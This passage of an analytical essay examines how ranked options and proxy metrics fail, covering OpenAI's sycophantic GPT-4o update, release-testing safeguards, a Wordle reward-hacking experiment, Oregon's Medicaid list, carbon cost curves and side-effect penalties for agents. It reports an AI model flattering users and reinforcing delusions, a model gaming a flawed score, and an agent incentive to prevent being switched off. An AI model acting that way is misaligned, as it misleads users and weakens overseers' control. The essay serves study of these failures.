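OpenAI intended the April adjustments to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of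 ChatGPT develops over time.

Each adjustment had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The booking firm's table relied on the assumption that no change alters the effect of another, and that assumption probably didn't hold for this update. Separate tests, however accurate, can't reveal harm that comes from a combination of changes.

OpenAI also chose among whole models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They A/B tested these on some users, and the winner was a version that employees called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. By then, the return rate had become an important metric at the company.

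The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good too. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules for the model discouraged it.

Expert testers, who try each new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, the only warning came from a few people's impressions, which the company had to weigh against good figures. It released the update because the users in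 the trial liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

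The incident combines both failures. OpenAI trusted the top option in a short ranked list, and that option contained a series of changes that had each passed a test. The March version also shows a weakness of comparing each update only with the previous one, because any harm that gets through becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison.

### What has happened since

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

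The first published measurements came with the next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on fixed test messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Both comparisons use the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version.

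OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is weaker evidence of reduced sycophancy. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* acknowledges that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against visible flattery may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The sample of real answers is better evidence than the fixed messages, but it would also miss any sycophancy that the rating method could not recognise.

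Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a statement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on its user forum. Testing for sycophancy made sense because training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to the title of a *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher cited in *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

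OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after paying users complained. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, but those users were attached to it, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions.

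Sycophancy has not gone away. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies with the same 60 opening messages. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the paper found no significant trend since 2024.

They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, apparently because it also gave them useful information. A version instructed to be more sycophantic supported the user's leaning in 77% of its arguments. This removed most of the benefit but did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot.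 Users also rated the sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable.

That last result is hard to reconcile with HH's success. Perhaps users preferred HH for its other improvements, or its flattery was milder than the experiment's. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does limited harm to an average decision, but averages can hide rare and severe cases. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody can attribute those cases as a group to an update that lasted a few days. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then reinforced their delusions, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI answered that its protections for young users lead the industry.

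### Why small gains deserve suspicion

Most product teams choose changes much as OpenAI did, by releasing those that raise the tracked metric in an A/B test. Users are assigned at random, so the two groups differ only by luck and the change itself, and the measured gain is right on average. The test gives no such estimate for effects the team does not record.

Those effects aren't necessarily smaller when the gain is smaller. A new reward signal alters the training of every answer, whether it raises daily use by 2% or by 0.02%. A hidden harm as bad as losing 0.1% of daily use would be small compared with the first gain but five times the size of the second, even though both changes passed the test.

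Small measured gains are also more likely than large ones to be losses in reality. Suppose true effects on daily use and errors in the test are each normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1%. Then a measured gain of 0.3% has a 2% chance of actually being a loss, and a measured gain of 0.05% has a 36% chance.

A large gain on the metric is reassuring only if the harm is unrelated to the gain. Flattery can both bring people back and mislead them, so a more flattering model may gain more on the metric and do more harm. A team should therefore ask why the top-ranked model gained the most, as well as whether the smallest gains are worth having.

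### Guardrail metrics

A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that can block a change even when the tracked metric improves. The team lists the harms a change might cause, chooses a measure for each, such as the number of complaints or wrong answers, and decides how much worse each measure may get. It must set these limits before the test, because a small decline is easy to excuse afterwards when everyone likes the change. After the test, it blocks any change that crossed a limit.

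Guardrails work for harms that somebody has named, that appear during the test and that are large enough to measure. OpenAI had guardrails in April 2025, but none for sycophancy. Adding many more makes false alarms more likely. With twenty independent guardrails that each have a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. To keep releasing updates, a team will then loosen the limits, which lets more small harms through.

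Guardrails can also give conflicting results. Before releasing a new model in August 2026, OpenAI tested it in simulated conversations with difficult users and found a statistically significant decline in how it handled self-harm. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both results and the company's plan to keep monitoring and investigate the difference. The simulations were deliberately hard and do not represent typical use, so the decision to release the model may have been right. But experiments with real users can easily miss changes in rare cases.

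### Fifty harms too small to see

Suppose a company surveys users in every A/B test, and 80% say that the chatbot's advice helped them. This share is its guardrail. Over a year the company tests fifty changes, and each one truly lowers the share by 0.1 percentage points. Each test surveys 100,000 users with the change and 100,000 without it. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

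√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100,000) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points

The company blocks a change if the measured decline is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which requires a decline of more than 1.645 × 0.18, or 0.29 points. A decline that large is about three times the true harm and appears in 14% of tests. The guardrail therefore blocks about seven of the fifty changes. The other 43 pass because none shows a significant decline, but together they lower the share of satisfied users from 80% to 75.7%.

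The company would need about 2 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting each harm. It could instead require proof that a change lowers the share by less than 0.1 points. With 100,000 users per group, however, this rule would also block 86% of harmless changes.

An easier remedy is to look at the fifty results together. If the tests are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.025 points, and an average decline of 0.1 points is four times that. The company has to include the seven changes that the guardrail blocked, because those had the worst measurements. The other 43 alone would show an average decline of only about 0.05 points.

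### Long-running holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a random set of users who receive none of the changes for a long period, such as a year. At the end, the company compares them with everyone else. In the example above, comparing 2,000 holdout users with 2,000 others would reveal the 4.3-point decline about 95% of the time, because the small harms would have added up to a large one.

Holdouts can also reveal harms that come from combinations of changes or take months to develop, including the slow changes in people's use of ChatGPT that OpenAI said it had overlooked. They provide a fixed baseline too. If OpenAI had kept a group on a version from before March 2025, it could have compared both sycophantic updates with that version.

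The holdout comparison doesn't identify which of the changes caused harm, and it covers only what the company measures. It also misses harm that spreads to both groups, such as when users pass bad advice on to friends. Rare harms are hard to detect even in large groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 70 people in a group of 100,000. If a year's changes raised that number to 84, the difference of 14 would be barely larger than its standard error of 12, so the company would probably overlook a 20% increase. Holdout users also go without improvements, including safety fixes, so a company may have good reasons to end the comparison early.

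### Metrics kept out of the optimisation

A team can check a result independently by dividing its measures into two sets. It uses the first set to train models and pick candidates, and looks at the second only afterwards. If scores on the first set improve while scores on the second decline, the optimisation has probably exploited a flaw in the first. The gold-model experiments with chatbot answers used this method.

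The second set gradually loses its independence if the team keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose ten bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. A team that tries them until one passes has about a 40% chance of releasing a bad model. The set loses its independence entirely when the check becomes a training reward, as a sycophancy score did for GPT-5.

Writing a check after training has finished keeps it from influencing the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies some alignment tests that the company made this way, and warns that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) considers the same approach for metrics that people might game. People cannot prepare for a metric that does not exist yet, but whoever chooses it later could be unfair or corrupt. In both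 cases, the check still covers only what its designers thought of.

### Expert review and random audits

Expert reviewers can find a harm that nobody has defined. They use the product at length before release, preferably without seeing the test results, and write down whatever bothers them. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give their objections, which is difficult if the company waits until it has a popular candidate. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed a symptom of the problem, but the company had no rule for letting their impressions outweigh a successful A/B test.

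Manheim recommends a related exercise in which people imagine how a metric could go wrong before they adopt it. Someone who had asked what sort of bad answer would earn a thumbs-up might well have thought of flattery. Reviewers are less likely to find harms that are rare, take weeks to appear or affect people unlike themselves. They may also object to something harmless just because it is new.

Random audits can estimate the average harm from hidden side effects among options near the break-even point. Suppose a company releases 200 changes a year that each raise daily use by less than 0.05%. Auditors pick 20 at random and study each for weeks by reading conversations, interviewing users and running a larger test. For each change, they estimate how much daily use the company would give up to avoid the side effects they find. If these estimates average 0.08% with a standard deviation of 0.1%,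 the standard error is about 0.02%, and the company has good reason to stop releasing changes of this size. The sample has to be random, because auditing only the changes that drew complaints would exaggerate the average harm.

An audit of this kind can find harms that nobody had listed, if the auditors recognise them. It is poor at finding a few disastrous changes among many harmless ones. If 1% of the changes are disastrous, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one.

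Companies can sample conversations as well as changes. For example, OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 would give disallowed answers in conversations resembling real traffic. In early 2025, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its first hint of a problem came in March, when people wrote to Altman and other leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A modest random sample might have missed the problem, because if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, about half of all samples of 1,000 users would include none of them. Complaints and unexpected letters can reveal problems that a company's measurements were not designed to find, although their error rate is unknown.

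### A Wordle player that solved more games and played worse

In Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a secret five-letter word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. In August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* described an experiment with a small language model playing Wordle. The proxy was a deliberately flawed score that valued yellow tiles more than green ones. The experiment represented true value with a graded measure of quality that gave more credit for solving a game in fewer turns.

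The author first tried to make the model exploit the flawed score through reinforcement learning, and failed seven times. In the early attempts, exploiting the score earned hardly more reward than playing well. The author then wrote a program that collects yellow tiles for the first four or five turns before trying to solve the game, and trained the model to imitate it. On the same 200 secret words, the flawed score rose from 0.390 to 0.527 and the share of games solved rose from 0.530 to 0.645. Graded quality fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because the model took longer to finish. A team that used the share of games solved as its guardrail would have approved this model.

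An earlier candidate had seemed to show a similar effect, with quality falling by 0.051. When the author repeated the training and used a less noisy test, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002. The first result was due to chance, and the author withdrew it.

The author also tested whether records of a well-behaved model's games could expose a bad model before anyone let it play. The method, called *off-policy evaluation*, weights each recorded game by how much more likely the new model was to make the same guesses. Most of the games count if the two models play alike, but if they play very differently, a few games carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. An alarm goes off when the effective share of usable games falls below 5%.

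| New model | Graded quality | Usable share of games | Guesses the old model would hardly ever make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | About the same | 64% | 5% |
| Much better player | Higher | 3% | 1% |
| Worse player | Lower | 12% | 12% |
| Three models that exploit the flawed score | Lower | 0% | 15–16% |

The alarm went off for all three exploiting models, but it also went off for the much better player and not for the worse one. It detects how far a model has moved from the old one, whatever the direction. The lack of an alarm for the worse player was still useful, because it meant that the estimate could be trusted. That model's flawed score, estimated from the records, was 0.365, close to the actual 0.355 and below the old model's 0.396, so a team could have rejected the model without a live test.

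For a fairer comparison, the author matched the model that solved more games but played worse with a harmless model that had moved about as far from the old one. The author tested whether six statistics computed from the records could distinguish exploitation from mere distance. Four pointed towards the exploiting model, but none met the criterion set beforehand, that a statistic must track the gap between score and quality more closely than it tracks distance.

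The last column of the table separates the harmless models from the harmful ones. But all the results come from one small model and one flawed score, and the author did not build the two cases most likely to break the pattern: a model that exploits the score with ordinary guesses, and one that plays well but has unusual preferences. The author still had to let a new model play and then grade its games to find out whether it had improved.

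## Ranked lists in public policy: Oregon's treatments and carbon cuts

Product teams can run an A/B test before they release a change, but governments often have to choose between options without testing them. One common method is to rank the options by their ratio of cost to benefit, lowest first, then fund them in order until the money runs out or the total benefit reaches a target. Oregon tried this with medical treatments, and energy analysts use it for measures that cut carbon emissions.

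### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant and died amid much publicity (Bodenheimer, 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, thought a state short of money should drop its least effective treatments rather than remove people from the programme. In 1989 the legislature adopted his plan to cover everyone below the federal poverty level. An 11-member commission would rank treatments, and the legislature would draw a line across the ranking and pay for everything above it.

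The commission matched each condition with a treatment and started with a formula:

cost of the treatment / (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

Quality of life ran from 0 for death to 1 for good health. To place conditions on this scale, interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians in early 1990 and asked them to rate symptoms and limitations, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). The commission had adapted the scale from a Californian one, on which a group of complaints that includes toothache lowers the value of a year by 0.17. Relieving six people of such a complaint for a year therefore counts slightly more than keeping one person alive and well for that year.

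The 1990 draft put some minor treatments next to life-saving ones. David Hadorn, a physician, gave the figures behind four of them in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

| Treatment | Cost | Improvement | Years it lasts | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | 376 |
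| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 377 |

An ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, can kill the woman, and untreated appendicitis is often fatal too. All four treatments cost about $120 per unit of benefit. The surgery for ectopic pregnancy costs just over 100 times as much as the tooth cap and, by the formula, does just over 100 times as much good.

DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the draft list conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. They attribute this to the list ranking cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb sucking, above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. According to CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements plan using prioritized list medical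 services*, the commission's chair called the list "disastrous" and recalled that the computer had made nappy rash a top health concern. The commission never sent the draft to the legislature.

Oregon might still have paid for every appendectomy, since the four treatments in the table were no lower than about halfway down the list, and the legislature later funded about four fifths of the list that replaced it. The order of two options matters only when the money runs out between them or when the state can afford just one. But the commissioners had good reason to worry about the whole ranking, because a formula that placed these pairs side by side would presumably do the same near the funding line.

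### Poor data or the wrong metric

Much of the data was bad. The chair found that most of the necessary cost-effectiveness figures did not exist, and the commission had to rely on doctors' judgement for the outcomes of most treatments. The $38 price for a tooth cap also looks too low. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) used $500 as a plausible price in an experiment. At that price, a cap would cost about $1,560 per unit of benefit and rank far below appendicitis. The most notorious comparison may therefore have resulted more from a wrong price than from the formula. According to the letter *Cost Containment in Oregon*, the health policy analyst David Eddy also blamed errors in the cost data, vague descriptions of health states, and values that the method left out.

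Hadorn argued that better data would not have fixed the list, because the formula did not include the *rule of rescue*. This is the strong duty people feel to save someone whose life is in danger, even when the same money would do more good spread over many small benefits. Even with perfectly accurate prices, enough tooth caps would still have equaled one life-saving operation under the formula.

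Baron and Ubel tested whether people reject such a ranking even when it is based on their own judgements. They gave 70 people a list of 16 treatments with prices, such as $10,000 for appendicitis surgery and $300 for removing warts, and asked how much good each treatment did for its price. Each person then saw the treatments ranked by their own answers and could mark any that seemed too high or too low. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move up treatments that were expensive or greatly benefited each patient.

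Wrong prices can't explain this, since the participants saw the same prices both times. The tendency was weak, though, with an average correlation of about 0.1 between a treatment's price and the wish to move it up. It also doesn't prove that the revised order was better. Baron and Ubel think people looking at a list focus on its most prominent feature, the benefit to one patient, and give too little weight to cost and to how many patients the same money could treat. If they are right, some of the objections to Oregon's draft came from readers making this mistake.

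The ratings may also have been distorted. In an earlier study that Baron and Ubel cite, people rated life with a small, nearly painless cyst on the hand at 92, where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health. Taken literally, this rating means the cyst is about a twelfth as bad as death, which few people would accept if asked directly. Asking better questions might correct this kind of error, but more clinical research wouldn't.

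Bad data probably caused some of the strangest placements, but because of the metric, correcting a few prices would not have satisfied the commission. Nobody can say how much the data and the metric each contributed, because the commission dropped the formula instead of rerunning it with better figures.

### Reordering by hand

The commission next sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life last. Within each category the commission considered effectiveness and cost, and then moved individual treatments "by hand" where the result seemed wrong. The 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

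In August 1992 the federal government refused permission for the plan, saying it would discriminate against disabled people (HHS, *Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver*, 1992). Federal lawyers thought the public's ratings might reflect prejudice about life with a disability. The commission removed the survey ratings and had a computer sort the treatments by whether they prevented death and by what they cost. It then adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand (State of Oregon, *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*). Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items ended up almost where they had been on the earlier list, which suggests that the commissioners' judgement decided the order more than either method did.

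Accounts differ on where the funding line fell when the plan began on 1 February 1994. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *The Oregon Health Plan* (2004) puts it at line 606 of 745 on the first federally approved list, which included mental health and addiction services. Other accounts put it at 565 of 696. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* put it at 568 of 688 when approval came in March 1993. All three versions fund between 81% and 83% of the list.

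The plan brought more than 100,000 people into Medicaid, and it covered organ transplants. Health Economics Research, Inc.'s *Evolution of the Oregon Health Plan*, a federally funded evaluation, found that the plan denied "few services of consequence". One of those few was surgery for adults with painful hernias. Young men whose jobs involved lifting often could not work without it, and in Roseburg surgeons donated their time and a hospital donated an operating room for a weekend "hernia day".

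Others found ways around the funding line. Oregon did not normally pay to remove tonsils, but it did if they caused a child to stop breathing during sleep, and the evaluators heard that this diagnosis was becoming more common. Goodhart's law would predict this increase, which makes the state's records a less reliable guide to what its children suffer from.

The draft list had treatments in the wrong order throughout. On the list that Oregon used, any harm came from treatments at the bottom that the state did not cover. The booking firm lost value by continuing past its break-even point, whereas a hernia patient lost out because Oregon stopped before reaching a treatment that was worth more than its rank implied.

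The savings were small. The state estimated that treatments below the line made up about 10% of medical spending. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites an analysis by Oberlander and colleagues that put the saving at only 2%. Much of the expensive care was high on the list. The state also needed federal approval to move the line, so when money ran short, it charged premiums and excluded most full-time students, even though Kitzhaber had designed the list to avoid removing people from coverage.

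Later legislatures moved the line further up the list. By 2007 it was close to a range that DiPrete and Coffman warned contained some serious but treatable conditions. It has not moved since 2012, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*. The federal government has told Oregon that by 1 January 2027 it must stop using the line to decide coverage. The state will then cover medically necessary care for more conditions, including fibromyalgia and tension headaches. Oregon Health Authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026) estimates that the additional services will raise the agency's payments to health plans by 0.7%. Denying that care therefore seems to have saved very little, even though 171 of the list's 641 entries fell below the line in 2026.

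### Cost per tonne of carbon

A *marginal abatement cost curve* is a chart of measures for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Each measure is a bar whose width is the number of tonnes it would avoid and whose height is its cost per tonne. Analysts arrange the bars from cheapest to most expensive, and a government adopts measures from the left until the widths add up to its target. The consulting firm McKinsey made these charts popular in the late 2000s.

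Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, list what the charts tend to leave out. Cost per tonne excludes other benefits, such as cleaner air when a coal plant closes, and usually excludes non-financial drawbacks, such as the disruption of having builders in the house. Charts that assess each measure separately also leave out overlaps, such as a better boiler saving less carbon in a house that is already insulated.

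The charts also show a single moment, but some measures take decades. Suppose a region must cut its emissions by 40,000 tonnes a year within 25 years. Cheap measures can provide 20,000 almost at once, while an expensive rail network can increase the annual cut by at most 1,000 tonnes each year. If the region starts both now, it can reach 45,000. If it follows the ranking and waits ten years to start the railway, it reaches only 35,000 and misses the target. In *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2014) conclude that it can be right to start costly measures before the cheap ones run out.

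Many charts begin with measures of negative cost, which save more money than they cost. Here the ranking goes wrong even if every figure is accurate and nothing is missing. Take two invented measures for a school:

| Measure | Net cost per year | Tonnes avoided per year | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the roof | −$2,000 | 20 | −$100 |
| Replace the lights | −$1,000 | 2 | −$500 |

The lights rank first because they have the lower cost per tonne, even though insulation saves twice as much money and ten times as much carbon. Avoiding more tonnes improves the rank of a measure that costs money but worsens the rank of one that saves money, because the cost or saving is divided by more tonnes. A measure that saved $1,000 and avoided a hundredth of a tonne would score −$100,000 per tonne and rank above both.

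Taylor (2012) describes this flaw in *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* and proposes putting first the measures that no other measure beats on both money and carbon. If the school can put a price on carbon, it can instead add the money saved to the value of the tonnes avoided. At $50 a tonne, insulation is worth $3,000 a year and the lights $1,100. The mistake does harm only if the school has money or staff time for just one of the two.

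The problem is therefore at the top of the list, where a chooser would least expect it. Those measures are also suspect because, if they really save money, it is unclear why nobody has already taken them. Bostrom and Sandberg raise the same question about changes to the human body. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, a landlord may not insulate a building because he would pay for the work while the tenants enjoyed the lower bills. Sometimes the measure has a cost that the analysts did not count.

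### Fuel from crops

An uncounted effect can cancel all the carbon savings credited to ethanol made from maize. Burning the ethanol releases carbon that the maize took from the air while growing, so it is counted as less damaging than petrol. But when farmers sell maize for fuel, less is left for food and animal feed. Prices rise, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest or grassland to grow more, which releases the carbon stored there. Analysts call this *indirect land-use change*.

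Searchinger and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* that, before counting land-use change, petrol emits 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy and maize ethanol emits 74, about 20% less. Land-use change added 104 grams, bringing ethanol to 177 after rounding, nearly twice the figure for petrol. Any land-use emissions above 18 grams would cancel ethanol's benefit.

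Later estimates are mostly much lower, but they fall on both sides of that threshold. Hertel and colleagues (2010) estimated 27 grams. California's regulator used 30 grams in 2009 and about 20 from 2015. A model that Valin and colleagues (2015) ran for the European Commission gave 14 grams for maize ethanol and 231 for palm oil biodiesel, partly because growers drain peatland to plant palms. Ethanol plants have also become more efficient, so land-use emissions can be higher before they cancel the benefit.

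The dispute has lasted because nobody can observe indirect clearing separately from the other reasons people clear land. Modellers have to assume how much higher prices raise yields and reduce food consumption, and what kind of land farmers convert. They must also decide how to spread a single release of carbon over years of fuel production. Hertel and colleagues divided about 800 grams by 30 years to get 27, but dividing by 100 years would have given 8. In 2022 Lark and colleagues used data on American cropland to estimate that ethanol made under the US fuel mandate was probably at least 24% more carbon-intensive than petrol. Other researchers replied that this overstated both the new cropland and the carbon lost from its soil.

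There is strong evidence that the effect exists and that counting it as zero was wrong. The evidence on whether maize ethanol does net harm is much weaker. The case for net harm is far stronger for palm oil grown on drained peat.

If the land-use emissions exceed the saving, and early litres displace as much food as later ones, then every litre does net harm, including the first. Stopping sooner would reduce the damage but would not make the remaining fuel worthwhile. A guardrail metric can also miss the problem. In 2009 the European Union stopped counting fuel from recently cleared forest towards its targets, but a farmer could comply by selling fuel crops from old fields while somebody else cleared forest to grow the missing food.

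### The case for an explicit list

A defender of ranking can point out that people found these faults because the ranking was written down. Anyone could see that Oregon's draft put tooth caps beside surgery for ectopic pregnancy, and the commission abandoned the draft before it affected any patients. Federal lawyers could object to the disability ratings because the method was public. The commission also reviewed the list every two years; for example, it moved cochlear implants up when evidence of their results improved. *History of the Prioritized List*, Heatherington's 2026 testimony to the legislature, defended the list as a transparent alternative to dropping groups of people whenever the budget was tight.

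Decisions made without a ranked list can do as much harm and draw less protest. Bodenheimer notes that other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid "with little or no fuss", while Oregon drew national outrage for a plan that insured more people. Comparing Oregon's list with an ideal one overlooks the realistic alternative, which was often a budget cut whose victims were not on any list.

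The defence is weaker when only the ranking is public. Kesicki and Ekins complain that abatement cost curves often hide their assumptions, and a reader who sees only a bar marked −$500 per tonne can't tell that the measure avoids just two tonnes. Some errors are also harder to notice than others. Most people know that appendicitis is worse than a damaged tooth, but few could tell from a figure for ethanol that it left out emissions from clearing forest on another continent. Searchinger and colleagues needed a model of world agriculture to challenge that figure, and they were able to challenge it because earlier analysts had published what they counted.

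## Agents penalised for side effects

A designer tells a robot to cross a room as quickly as possible. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because going around would take longer and the objective covers only time. The objective leaves out the vase, like diversity in the content feed. The designer could add the vase to the objective, but the room also contains a lamp, a cat and a cup of tea, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone.

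The general remedy is a *side-effect penalty*, which lowers an option's score in proportion to how much the option changes the surroundings:

score = gain on the task − λ × measured change

Here λ is the gain the designer would give up to avoid one unit of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette to explain what the formula should achieve. The robot should go round the vase, because saving a few seconds is not worth breaking it, but a robot cook should still break the eggs it needs for an omelette. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the robot cook from making the omelette.

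If λ times the measured change equalled the hidden harm, the score would be m + h, the true value. Designers can hope for a rough match at best. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the usual reason for expecting one, which is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the earlier argument about changes to an optimised thing applies. The designer still has to decide what to compare the surroundings with, how to measure the difference and how large to make λ.

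### What to compare with

The obvious baseline is the room as it was at the start. This works if nothing but the robot changes the room. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using a *gridworld*, a simulated floor of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach another square, and touching the sushi doesn't help it get there sooner. But once the customer has eaten, the room can't return to its starting state, and the agent receives a penalty for the difference. The agent therefore takes the sushi off the belt.

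This incentive disappears if the penalty is measured against what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, because the customer would have eaten anyway. But this baseline creates another incentive. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

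Both penalised agents did worse than agents with no penalty. On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best possible, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Agents with an unsuitable baseline scored 0 in each case under some penalties, even though Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty sizes and kept the best.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent both problems. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing for that step. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt and no further penalty for leaving it off. Because some effects take time, the comparison also has to project the later results of both acting and doing nothing. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later,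 and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) describes a fault in the stepwise inaction baseline. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalised immediately for everything the open door may lead to. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent leaves it open. In a more serious example, an agent driving a car accelerates towards a crossing where it will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent is penalised for the death when it accelerates and receives no further penalty for failing to brake. Some offsetting is therefore useful, but stepwise inaction removes the incentive for all of it.

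Vika proposes going back to comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, but rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact, so that it has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off. They add that doing nothing is not always safe. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car hardly counts as damage.

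### How to measure the change

A room measures three squares by three and has a box in the middle. A robot can push the box but not pull it, so once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, and it can't move the box out of a corner.

A simple measure of change is 1 if the robot can no longer restore the baseline and 0 if it can. A box against a wall and a box in a corner both score 1, although the robot has more choices left when the box is against a wall. Breaking one vase also scores the same as breaking a hundred.

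Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead. In its simplest form, this is the share of all possible states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

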